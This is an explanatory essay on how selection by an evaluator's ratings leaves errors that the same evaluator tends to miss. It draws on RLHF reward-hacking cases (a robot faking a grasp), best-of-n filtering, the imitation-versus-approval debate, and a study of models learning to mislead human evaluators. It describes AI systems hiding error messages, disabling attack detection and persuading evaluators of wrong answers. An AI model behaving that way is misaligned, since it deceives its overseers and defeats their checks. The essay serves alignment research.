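# Why errors selected by an evaluator's own ratings are hard for that evaluator to detect

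## How selection by an evaluator changes which errors remain

Developers commonly improve an AI system by scoring its outputs and keeping or reinforcing those that score well. The *evaluator* is the person, learned model or suite of software tests that does the scoring. Some of an evaluator's mistakes are systematic. If it usually accepts a certain kind of error as correct, it has a *blind spot* for that kind of error. A system shaped by that evaluator's scores will tend to keep those errors and lose the others. Having the same evaluator inspect the result is then a weak check, because most of the remaining errors are of a kind it tends to accept.

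An early example comes from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training agents from human judgments of short videos. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let people judge depth.

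A person demonstrating a grasp would have been very unlikely to make that mistake. Under *imitation*, a developer trains a system to reproduce what people do, so the system also reproduces their mistakes. These are *copied errors*. Placing the hand in front of the camera was a *selected error*, one that remains or becomes common because the evaluator rated it highly.

### Training on approval

Copying only works if somebody can do the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the technical paper behind the post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out that people struggle to demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape should move, but can still recognise good movement when they see it. One of the simulated robots learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, collected in under an hour.

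The method runs three processes at once. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher predicted reward. A person compares pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict those picks, and its predictions are the agent's reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, so only the reward model scored the rest.

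The reward model's prediction can therefore differ from what the person would pick, and either can be wrong about whether the hand is holding the object. Whether the hand is holding the object is the *ground truth*, and only a check independent of the evaluator's opinion can settle it.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming in their model a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Random slips are fairly harmless because they mostly average out over hundreds or thousands of comparisons. But a person with a blind spot errs in the same direction every time, and the reward model cannot distinguish that error from a preference.

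Selection can also happen without training. In *best-of-n*, a system draws n outputs and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of how much repeated sampling improves a language model's results, includes this procedure with a reward model as the scorer. The evaluator may also be a language model that gives verdicts, called an *AI judge*. A cruder filter keeps every output that the evaluator accepts and discards the rest. This filter is the easiest to analyse, so we begin with it.

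### One hundred outputs

Suppose a system that copies people produces 100 outputs, 60 right and 40 wrong. Thirty of the errors are plain, and the evaluator catches each with a probability of 90%. The other ten are hidden, and it catches each with a probability of 10%. (All the numbers are invented, and the results are averages.)

If the evaluator simply reviews these outputs, it catches 27 plain errors and one hidden one, or 28 of 40. That 70% detection rate looks decent.

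If the same evaluator filters the outputs, it accepts 72 of them: 60 correct ones, three with plain errors and nine with hidden errors. If it then reviews these 72 afresh, it will catch, on average, 2.7 of the plain errors and 0.9 of the hidden ones, or 3.6 of the 12. Its catch rate has fallen from 70% to 30%, though the evaluator hasn't changed.

Filtering reduced the share of wrong outputs from 40% to 17%, so the filtered set is the better one to use. However, the evaluator is worse at detecting the errors that remain. A reviewer who caught 70% of the original errors and now finds 3.6 in the 72 remaining outputs might assume the same detection rate and estimate that there were about five errors, when there were actually twelve.

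The size of the drop follows from a short formula. Let $c$ be the chance that the evaluator catches a given error, which varies from error to error, and let $\bar c$ be its average over the copied errors. Among the errors that survive the filter, the average is

$$\bar c_{\text{selected}} = \bar c - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{1-\bar c}.$$

In the example this gives 0.7 − 0.12/0.3 = 0.3. If every error were equally hard to spot, the variance would be zero and filtering would not change the catch rate. So the rate falls whenever the evaluator finds some errors easier to spot than others, which is probably true of every real evaluator. How much it falls depends on how unequal the errors are in difficulty.

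Each further pass lowers the share of remaining errors that the evaluator would catch. If it filters the 72 outputs again, 8.4 errors remain, nearly all hidden, and another review would catch 13% of them. With more passes, this rate falls towards 10%, the evaluator's detection rate for hidden errors alone.

These figures depend on two assumptions, one of which is that every correct output passes. If the evaluator also rejects a tenth of the correct outputs, 18% of the outputs that pass are wrong, instead of 17%. The catch rate on the errors stays the same because it doesn't depend on the correct outputs.

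The 30% figure also depends on repeat reviews being independent given the type of error, so that a plain error missed once still has a 90% chance of being caught the next time. This is plausible for a tired person who overlooked something, but an evaluator that merely repeats its verdict will catch none of the twelve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a single-author preprint on spending computing power at inference time, models both cases. Each output has its own fixed chance of being accepted, and every review is an independent draw at that chance. The hundred outputs fit this model, with a 10% chance of acceptance for plain errors and 90% for hidden ones. When every output's chance is zero or one, all later reviews give the same verdicts as the first.

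Software tests usually give the same verdict every time they run on the same program. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied language models that write programs repeatedly until one passes. They used the modest tests of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, as the filter, and the much more extensive tests of HumanEval+ as a stand-in for ground truth. The HumanEval+ tests exposed wrong programs that had passed the filter. The researchers observe that these failures would have been invisible if the original tests had served as both the filter and the final evaluation.

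### More draws, harder tasks

It is tempting to think that a larger n solves this. Iyengar derives how far it can go for a system that draws n outputs on a task and submits a random one of those the evaluator accepts. If a fraction $a$ of all outputs are both correct and accepted, and a fraction $s$ are accepted, the chance of submitting a correct one is

$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right).$$

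If the proportions in the hundred outputs are the odds on a single task, $a$ is 0.60 and $s$ is 0.72. The chance of ending with an accepted output that is correct is then 60% with one draw, 77% with two, and 83% with five or a thousand. Extra draws only raise the chance that the evaluator accepts an output, and 17% of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

Strict best-of-n selection takes the highest-scoring output instead of any output that passes, so its accuracy is limited by the share of correct outputs among those with the very highest scores. That limit can be higher or lower than the one for accepting any passing output, and an evaluator's average accuracy isn't enough to determine it. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak evaluators on two public sets of questions. On the mathematics set MATH-500, the top-scored answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with roughly 81% for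 accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, which is lower than the accuracy achieved with a single verdict from an AI judge.

The filter also does worse on hard tasks than the example of a hundred outputs suggests, because fewer of the outputs are right. If only 10 of the 100 are right, and the evaluator and the mix of errors stay the same, the filter passes those 10 and 27 of the 90 errors, so 73% of the accepted outputs are wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematical reasoning. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one, then had human experts regrade a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed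 five to eight.

Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to every wrong program that passed the filter. Even when they treated computation as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It could be zero for a weak model if the penalty for its wrong programs exceeded the benefit from its correct ones.

Two different rates in this literature have nearly the same name. Here, the *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts, which in the example is 30% for the copied errors and 70% for the selected ones. Rao and colleagues and Stroebl and colleagues instead count the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 17% in the example.

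As models get stronger, the share of accepted programs that are wrong can fall while the share of wrong programs that are accepted rises. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed the tests. Iyengar looked only at wrong programs and found that the HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by the far stronger GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes pass these tests more often. This can happen without any selection by the tests, so a low catch rate doesn't by itself prove that selection has occurred.

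### Bringing in another evaluator

A *held-out evaluator* is one whose scores played no part in training or selection. It helps find the remaining errors only if its blind spots differ from those of the evaluator whose scores were used.

| Evaluator | Plain errors caught | Hidden errors caught | Share of the 40 copied errors caught | Share of the 12 selected errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that did the filtering | 90% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
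| Held out, same blind spot | 90% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| Held out, opposite blind spot | 10% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Held out, equally good on both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The evaluator with the opposite blind spot is the best of the four at finding the selected errors, although it finds only 12 of 40 copied errors. Anyone who chose a reviewer by testing candidates on ordinary human mistakes would therefore pick the wrong one for finding selected errors. Even the evaluator that is mediocre on all types of error finds more of the selected errors than the original evaluator does.

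The formula for the general case looks much like the earlier one. If $d$ is the chance that the other evaluator catches a given error, its average over the selected errors is

$$\bar d_{\text{selected}} = \bar d - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,d)}{1-\bar c}.$$

The covariance measures whether the two evaluators find the same errors easy to detect. When it is zero, the newcomer does as well on selected errors as on copied ones. When it is positive, there is *transfer*, meaning that the other evaluator also misses errors that the first one selected. A newcomer that has never seen the outputs but shares the blind spot completely catches 30%. This is still better than an original evaluator that only repeats itself, though three quarters of the advantage comes from checking the three plain errors a second time.

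Where real evaluators fall on this scale has to be measured, and at least one result is discouraging. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers in a public dataset fooled six or more of eight AI judges. This matters for the usual remedy, a *panel*, which combines the verdicts of several evaluators by averaging, voting or requiring unanimity.

Using a good held-out evaluator as a second filter improves the outputs but makes that evaluator less useful for measuring the errors that remain. If the evaluator with the opposite blind spot screens the 72 surviving outputs, it removes 8.4 of the 12 errors, and under 6% of what is left is wrong. But if it then reviews the outputs it has just passed, it catches 30% of the remaining errors, for the same reason as before. A developer therefore has to choose between using an evaluator to improve the outputs and reserving it to measure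 them.

### Filtering a pool and training a model

So far the pool has been fixed, and a filter can only remove things from it. The number of hidden errors fell from ten to nine, but their share rose. Training changes what the system produces, so it can also create errors that were never in the original pool, as it did with the robot hand.

Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem with the video game Pong when they fitted the reward model only to clips from the beginning of training, then let the agent keep maximising the reward that the model predicted. The model had captured only part of what matters in the game, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Most of the preference labels in these tests came from the game's true score rather than human judgment, so the fault lay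 in the reward model.

The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons while the agent learns. This corrects errors that only the reward model misses, because strange new behaviour soon appears in the clips and the person marks it down. It can't help with errors that the person also misses. If people had compared more clips of the robot hand filmed the same way, they would have kept approving the fake grasp, so the actual fix was to change what they saw.

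Before training, the evaluator accepts 72 of the hundred outputs. If training turns all 30 plain errors into hidden ones and improves nothing else, the evaluator accepts 96, while accuracy stays at 60%. If training instead raises accuracy to about 94% and leaves the mix of errors unchanged, the evaluator also accepts 96. Only a check against ground truth, or an evaluator with different blind spots, could distinguish the two cases. Most real training presumably falls between these extremes, with some real learning and some shift towards errors that the evaluator accepts.

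Developers often filter a model's outputs and then train on the ones that pass, including any wrong outputs the filter missed. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn to exploit gaps in the tests, though their own experiments did not include training.

Rao and colleagues did train. They took a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and repeatedly trained it to prefer solutions that the verifier had accepted. With two samples per problem its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.9 to 21.7. With sixteen samples, and about three times as many training pairs, it reached only 20.7. The drop is only one point, though that is more than the reported spread of 0.3 to 0.5 points around each average. The researchers also offer a second cause besides wrong answers that pass, namely that solutions found only after many draws are unusual ones which force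 a larger and less stable change in the model. Still, eight times the sampling bought nothing. (How far selection among n draws can move a system away from plain copying has a formal limit, which figures in the dispute over whether copying is safer.)

### Where blind spots come from

An evaluator may lack the information needed to detect an error. With the robot hand, even an expert could not have judged the depth from the video. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which an AI assistant installs software for a user and can hide error messages. When no error appears, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or tried, failed and hid the message. If the user tends to assume that nothing went wrong, training on the user's ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. A test suite similarly lacks information if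 it never runs the input on which a program fails. The remedy is to give the evaluator more information, such as depth lines, full logs or extra tests.

An evaluator may also see everything it needs but lack the skill to judge it. Rao and colleagues gave the accepted mathematics solutions to two AI judges as well as to the human experts. In the hardest group, the experts found 49% wrong, while one AI judge reported 24% and the other 13%. Since a written solution is fully visible to its reader, the AI judges seem to have lacked skill, unless the experts were simply stricter. Longer logs or another camera would not help in this case, but a better evaluator, more time or a tool that does the hard part of the checking might.

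The remaining source is surface plausibility. An evaluator may have the facts and competence to judge an answer but still be swayed by its fluency, confident tone or resemblance to good work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models better at convincing people that their wrong answers are right. The arithmetic above treats each error as permanently plain or hidden, but a persuasive style can hide a plain error without changing its substance. Checks that ignore style, such as running the program or comparing the final number, are less vulnerable to this.

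In practice the three sources overlap. A person with five minutes to review a long program lacks time and perhaps skill, and so relies on how tidy the code looks. It matters which source dominates in a given case, because a remedy for one can leave the others unfixed, and because two evaluators who differ in skill may still be limited to the same view, such as that of a single camera.

Errors that survive selection can be hard for the evaluator to detect even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. This is clearest in filtering, where all hundred outputs existed before the evaluator looked at any of them. In training, the algorithm makes whatever earned approval more likely, which for the robot included putting a hand in front of the lens.

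Lang and colleagues also define their terms without reference to intent. Their overestimation error is the amount by which the value a human would assign to a run, judging from what is visible, exceeds its real value. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the human sees, a system that does best by the human's estimate but falls short of the best real result must have at least one of two faults. It may produce more overestimation than a truly optimal system would, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may sacrifice real value to make its good work more visible. When outputs are simply right or wrong, the average overestimation error is the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted. That share is 12% for the hundred copied outputs and 36% after the imagined training that turned every plain error into a hidden one, regardless of what the model was trying to do.

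## Copying people or seeking their approval: the dispute among alignment researchers

If training on approval favours errors that the evaluator can't see, a developer could instead train the system to copy people. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, debated this option online around 2019 and 2020. A system that copies unaided people is only about as good as they are, so the researchers mostly discussed copying a person who has help.

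The help comes from *amplification*, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines as a procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model. The person might split a hard question into parts, give each part to a copy of the model, and combine their answers. The developer trains the model on the result, gives the improved model back to the person, and repeats the process.

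There are two ways to train on what this assisted person does. In *imitative amplification*, the model learns to give the assisted person's answers. With unlimited data, model size and training time, it would reproduce an enormous tree of people who ask one another questions. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human comparisons, called this tree HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In *approval-based amplification*, the assisted person scores the model's answers, and the model learns to give whatever scores highest.

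### Hubinger's case for copying

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), preferred imitation because he could say what perfect training would produce. He called a training objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that does perfectly on it is at least trying to do what people want. A model that imitates perfectly behaves like the tree of people. Since the developer chooses and instructs those people, Hubinger hoped to ensure that all the optimisation in the system comes from the people in the tree.

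A model that perfectly maximises approval is harder to describe. Hubinger pointed out that each round of training maximises approval, so the people in the tree would be consulting models that were also trained to maximise the approval of whoever asked. The final model's answers would therefore not necessarily be the ones the tree of people likes best. If people's approval can be gamed, which he thought extremely likely, misleading answers enter at every level, and the person at the top relies on them when scoring.

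One possible fix is for the person to write an answer first, then score the model's answer by how closely it matches their own. Hubinger doubted this would work, because seeing the model's answer may still change how the person scores it.

When a commenter asked why his definition includes the word "trying," Hubinger replied that the tree of people would still make honest mistakes, and he wanted a definition that tolerates them. His argument supports the claim that imitation contains no step that searches for answers people would wrongly accept, but he wasn't promising fewer errors.

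William Saunders, another alignment researcher, objected that the people in the tree might run that search themselves. Someone facing a hard question could have the helpers go through possible texts and return the one that would win the most approval. A model that copies this person would also copy the result, including any error the search turned up. Instructions could forbid such searches, but Saunders suspected that it would then take a lot more work to make the tree highly capable. He preferred to use imitation wherever people can solve a problem without search and to fall back on approval elsewhere, with safeguards such as automatically rejecting any answer outside a predefined safe class.

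Hubinger answered that banning search would make a tree of people less capable, not less safe, and that a carefully instructed tree was more likely to be uncompetitive than misaligned. That is a fair reply, but it means accepting that the tree may be much less capable. As another participant noted, a tree of people told to answer only simple arithmetic questions would be perfectly safe.

### Whether the evaluator needs repair anyway

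The computer scientist Wei Dai also worried about training AI to seek approval. He argued that, with enough computing power, reinforcement learning will eventually find an answer that exploits a weakness in the evaluator, and the high score will make that answer more common. He suspected that the successes reported so far depended on limited computation and wouldn't continue as it increased. So he asked why Christiano and Ought, a research organisation working on amplification, had moved from imitation towards approval.

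Christiano's main answer was that developers have to fix the evaluator's weaknesses however they train the system. He thought any competitive system would have to search over many options for the highest-scoring one when in use, because such a search is a good algorithm. An evaluator that the search can fool is therefore also a problem for a system trained to copy people. Dai replied that it still matters who runs the search. A person who knows the situation can decide how many candidates to test and avoid those likely to trigger a flaw, while a training algorithm applies the same procedure everywhere. I think Dai is right, because the number of candidates largely determines how common a hidden error can become, as the arithmetic below shows.

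Christiano called the underlying problem *informed oversight*. The evaluator needs all the information the system has about its own answer. Suppose someone wants an AI system to protect a network and rewards it when there seems to have been no attack. A search over actions can then find one that disables attack detection. Dai proposed that the evaluator give a low score to anything it doesn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that a developer who rules them out will fall behind one who doesn't. If the evaluator instead accepts an action because similar ones seemed to work before, it is again judging by appearances. Christiano also doubted that anyone could separate the actions an evaluator understands from those it doesn't, since it understands some consequences of every action but not others.

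Dai then asked whether the problem would remain if the model learned by copying. Christiano answered that copying removes the problem from the training objective, but that a developer would still need informed oversight to check what a sophisticated model had learned internally. He did not rely on copying because of concerns about competitiveness. Saunders similarly argued that, with limited computing power, it may be much easier for a system to find an answer that the assisted person approves of than to imitate that person. Both sides accepted that approval training pushes a model towards the evaluator's weaknesses, but they disagreed about whether copying was a practical alternative.

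### When the copier can't match the person

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano also objected to copying people. His example is a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

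By many natural measures of similarity, the best imitation is for the robot to fail every time. Take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

With the robot as $P$ and the person as $Q$, a robot that always fails scores log(1/0.05), or about 3. A robot that sometimes stacks slowly scores infinity, because the person never does that. Ordinary prediction training uses the opposite order, with the person as $P$. Then every robot that can't stack in three seconds scores infinity, so the measure doesn't rank slow success above failure.

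The person failed in this way on 5% of attempts, and the robot does so on 100%, though nobody approved of the failure. This is a serious exception to the idea that copying keeps errors as frequent as they are in people, which holds only when the copier is able to match the person. But anyone who checks whether the blocks are stacked will notice the error at once. It fools only an evaluator who checks whether the robot behaves like a person.

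The Arbital essay suggests falling back on maximisation, for instance by having a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. That brings back an evaluator with blind spots. Christiano later said he was mainly thinking of amplification, where the assisted person keeps improving until the model lacks the capacity to keep up. Dai suggested that the assisted person could simplify their answers to what the model can learn, as a teacher does for a child, and back off whenever learning stalls. By Dai's account, Christiano thought that imitation past that point would need a rather sophisticated notion of closeness.

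### Cohen's argument that copying is safe

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic about imitation. In *Just Imitate Humans?* he proposed recording how a group of people respond at a keyboard, training a policy to imitate them, and running many fast copies of it. In response to the block-stacking robot example, he agreed that an imitator may fail if it has too little data or approximates people poorly, but said a good one will learn every human ability it is capable of learning. He said that wishing for a system that simply solves the task is just wishing for safe general AI.

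Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue at length that a system trained to imitate people is unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and the difference would be easy to detect. The paper also rebuts six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator taking over its behaviour.

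David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a competent imitator of human decisions should recover an approximation of the planning that produced them. In the discussion under Cohen's post, he added that superhuman planning is probably simpler to represent than human planning with its quirks, so a model might learn it first. Cohen replied that the data would quickly rule out any hypothesis that predicts a takeover, since the people recorded in it don't attempt one. Krueger thought this a very good argument, but he pictured neural networks learning in sudden jumps, with a dangerous period between learning to plan and learning to plan like a person.

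*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. These requests rapidly become rarer. For events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the paper proves an upper limit on their likelihood when the imitator acts instead.

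This means that hidden errors people rarely make stay fairly rare. Neither the theorem nor the argument about extinction gives protection against the ones people make often. A system that perfectly copied a careless bookkeeper would be harmless to humanity, but it would repeat the bookkeeper's mistakes. Dai objected that a copier has to use capacity to reproduce such flaws, including a person's particular biases and error tendencies, while a system trained on reward can ignore them. He therefore expected capable reward-trained systems to arrive first.

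### Limits on how much selection can do

Some methods fall between pure copying and unlimited pursuit of approval because they limit how strongly they select for approval. One is quantilizing, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015 and Christiano later mentioned as a tricky but possibly helpful way to protect an evaluator. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by the evaluator's score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

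If the base produces an output $y$ with probability $D(y)$, the quantilizer produces it with probability

$$Q_q(y)\le\frac{D(y)}{q}.$$

Carey (2019) proves this in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* It holds because outputs outside the top fraction get probability zero, and those inside have their probabilities scaled up by $1/q$ so that they sum to one. At $q=1$ the quantilizer just copies the base, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to things the base might do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, states that the expected harm from sampling from the top 10% is at most ten times that of sampling from the base.

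Best-of-n has the same kind of limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that an output wins. Let $F(y)$ be the share of base outputs that score no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the share that score strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, then

$$\pi_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n\le n\,\bigl(F(y)-F^-(y)\bigr)=n\,\pi(y),$$

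where $\pi(y)$ is the output's probability in the base. The inequality holds because $a^n-b^n$ equals $a-b$ times a sum of $n$ terms, none larger than one when $a$ and $b$ are probabilities. More intuitively, an output can only win if it is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its chance of appearing in one.

Suppose a model trained to copy people makes a certain hidden error once in 1,000 outputs, and the evaluator rates outputs with that error above all others. The table shows how often each method would then produce the error.

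| Strength of selection | Most that any error can multiply | Quantilizer | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain copying) | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $q$ = 0.1, or $n$ = 10 | 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| $q$ = 0.01, or $n$ = 100 | 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| $q$ = 0.001, or $n$ = 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 63% |

Stronger selection also makes the error much easier to find for anyone who can recognise it. A ground-truth check of 50 outputs has about a 5% chance of finding the error under plain copying and a 99.5% chance under a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01.

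A developer is unlikely to get a warning from the usual measures of a reward model's quality. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure quality by how often the reward model and the true preferences disagree about which of two outputs from the base model is better. If the reward model ranks our error first when it belongs last, and is right about everything else, the disagreement is only about 0.2%, because few pairs contain the error. Yet with 1,000 draws, best-of-n using this reward model selects the error 63% of the time. Sriraman and Block prove that, as long as the disagreement is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ does as well as any method can at beating the base model's answers. They also find that too large an $n$ remains open to exploitation, and they propose a variant that holds back candidates the base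 model is unlikely to produce.

The limits also apply to whole kinds of error, because the probability of a kind is the sum of the probabilities of its individual outputs. They are useful only for kinds that are rare to begin with. In the example of a hundred outputs, hidden errors made up a tenth of the base, so a limit of ten times that share is 100% and rules out nothing.

Neither method can produce an error that the base model never makes. A base model that faithfully copied people demonstrating a grasp would therefore have prevented the error in which the robot put its hand in front of the camera. In practice the protection is weaker, because the base model is a neural network that gives some small probability to nearly everything.

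Repeated selection weakens the limit further. If a system picks each of ten successive actions from the better half of its options, a particular sequence can become about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as common as in the base distribution. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limits also multiply when a model is trained on the selected outputs and its new outputs are selected again, so three rounds of best-of-10 can make an output up to 1,000 times as common.

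Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the base model, measured by KL divergence. Christiano also mentioned this penalty as a possible safeguard. Beirami and colleagues give the ideal result of such training, in which the probability of each output $y$ is proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi(y)$ is its probability under the base model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as common as it was in the base model. That limit is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1, so whether the penalty keeps a system near its base model depends heavily on $\beta$, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

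Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks in which the score given to the system differed from the true goal. In one, a hopping robot earned its score for leaning forward, though the aim was to stay up and move ahead. In all three, a system trained to maximise the score did so but performed poorly on the true goal, where the quantilizers beat it. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer, with $q$ = 0.01, was substantially better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

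The theory requires a limit on the benefits that the score leaves out. If those benefits can be unlimited, as the omitted harms can, large benefits may offset large harms in a demonstrator's average, and a quantilizer might select only the harmful actions. Carey shows that in this case only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

### Copied errors have often passed an evaluator too

The case for copying depends on nobody having already filtered out the errors that are easier to notice. No realistic training data quite meets this condition. Writers reread their drafts before publishing them, so the mistakes in published text are the ones they missed or didn't recognise as mistakes.

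This selection is usually mild. A filter that accepts a share $s$ of its inputs can make any kind of error at most $1/s$ times as common, by the same reasoning as for the quantilizer. A writer who keeps nine sentences in ten can therefore make any hidden error at most 11% more common. But a writer who drafts twenty versions and publishes their favourite is running best-of-20 with themselves as the evaluator. Readers then select among published texts by repeating what they find convincing, so a false claim can spread widely because it is persuasive. Hubinger recognised a version of this risk when he hoped to keep such "memetic selection" out of the tree of people.

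If a writer publishes a false claim because they believe it, they will presumably miss the error every time they reread it, and so will a reviewer who shares the belief. Nobody in this dispute measured how well people detect their own mistakes, so we don't know how much a shared belief lowers the share of errors a reviewer catches.

Even so, I think most of the difference between copying people and seeking their approval remains for ordinary text. Many writers with different blind spots filtered that text before training began. Longer training moves a copying system towards the published mix of errors but not past it, while longer training on approval can keep moving a system towards whatever its evaluator overlooks.

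Curating the demonstrations further weakens the contrast between copying people and seeking their approval. Developers often pay people to write model answers and have a reviewer discard the poor ones. The errors that remain are ones the reviewer missed, so if a model copies the demonstrations faithfully, that reviewer will catch a smaller share of its errors too. The demonstrations may also come from a model rather than from people. Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 2, a language model, fine-tuned it on the winners of best-of-n. This is training by imitation, but a reward model selected the examples, and a hidden error can be up to $n$ times as common in them as it was before selection. We can therefore infer little about a system's errors from the fact that it "learned by imitation" unless we also know who or what chose the examples.

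The contrast is weakest for a copier trained against a *discriminator*, a second model trained to distinguish the copier's outputs from real human ones. The discriminator is an evaluator, and the copier keeps any departures from human behaviour that the discriminator doesn't detect. The factor-$n$ and $1/q$ limits don't apply, because training can produce outputs that were not in any base.

In addition, the discriminator checks only whether an output looks human, so common human mistakes pass even when they are obvious to an expert. A discriminator that has learned how often people make a particular mistake will even push the copier towards making it, because a system that never makes that mistake is easier to tell from a person.

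## A study of human evaluators under time limits, and its re-examination

Wen and colleagues measured how much harder errors become to spot once a model has trained on approval, which nobody in the dispute over copying and approval had done. They trained small language models to imitate worked examples, then trained them further on a stand-in for human approval. In 150 hours of work, human evaluators judged outputs from before and after the further training. That training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of the wrong outputs.

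A later re-examination changes what the study's result is evidence for. It found that in one of the two tasks, the training code cut off most of the text each question was about, so the model could rarely have worked out the right answer.

### How the experiment worked

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. A panel of three to five people with no time limit determined the right answers.

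The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Both models were first trained to imitate examples: Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on 531 answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B, a similar model for programming, on about 2,100 reference solutions. Evaluators' approval had not yet influenced which mistakes the models made, so those mistakes make a fair baseline.

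Reinforcement learning then trained each model to get higher scores. Wen and colleagues ran the reading experiment with two reward models. The *task-specific* one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments for questions of this kind. The *general* one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies and pick the better one.

There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' later verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. Passing all the tests, the study's measure of correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts.

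The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 programmers. The readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programmers were engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Readers had the passage and three minutes per question, enough time to read about a fifth of the passage at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which model had produced an output.

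The training used none of the human evaluators' verdicts, so the study measured transfer to those evaluators from a reward model or from two easy tests.

### More approval, nearly all of it for wrong outputs

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
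| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in the false positive rate as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, and the relative increase is about 60% in both cases. The share of wrong programs that programmers caught fell from 70% to 52%. Readers who judged the model trained on the task-specific reward did worse than chance.

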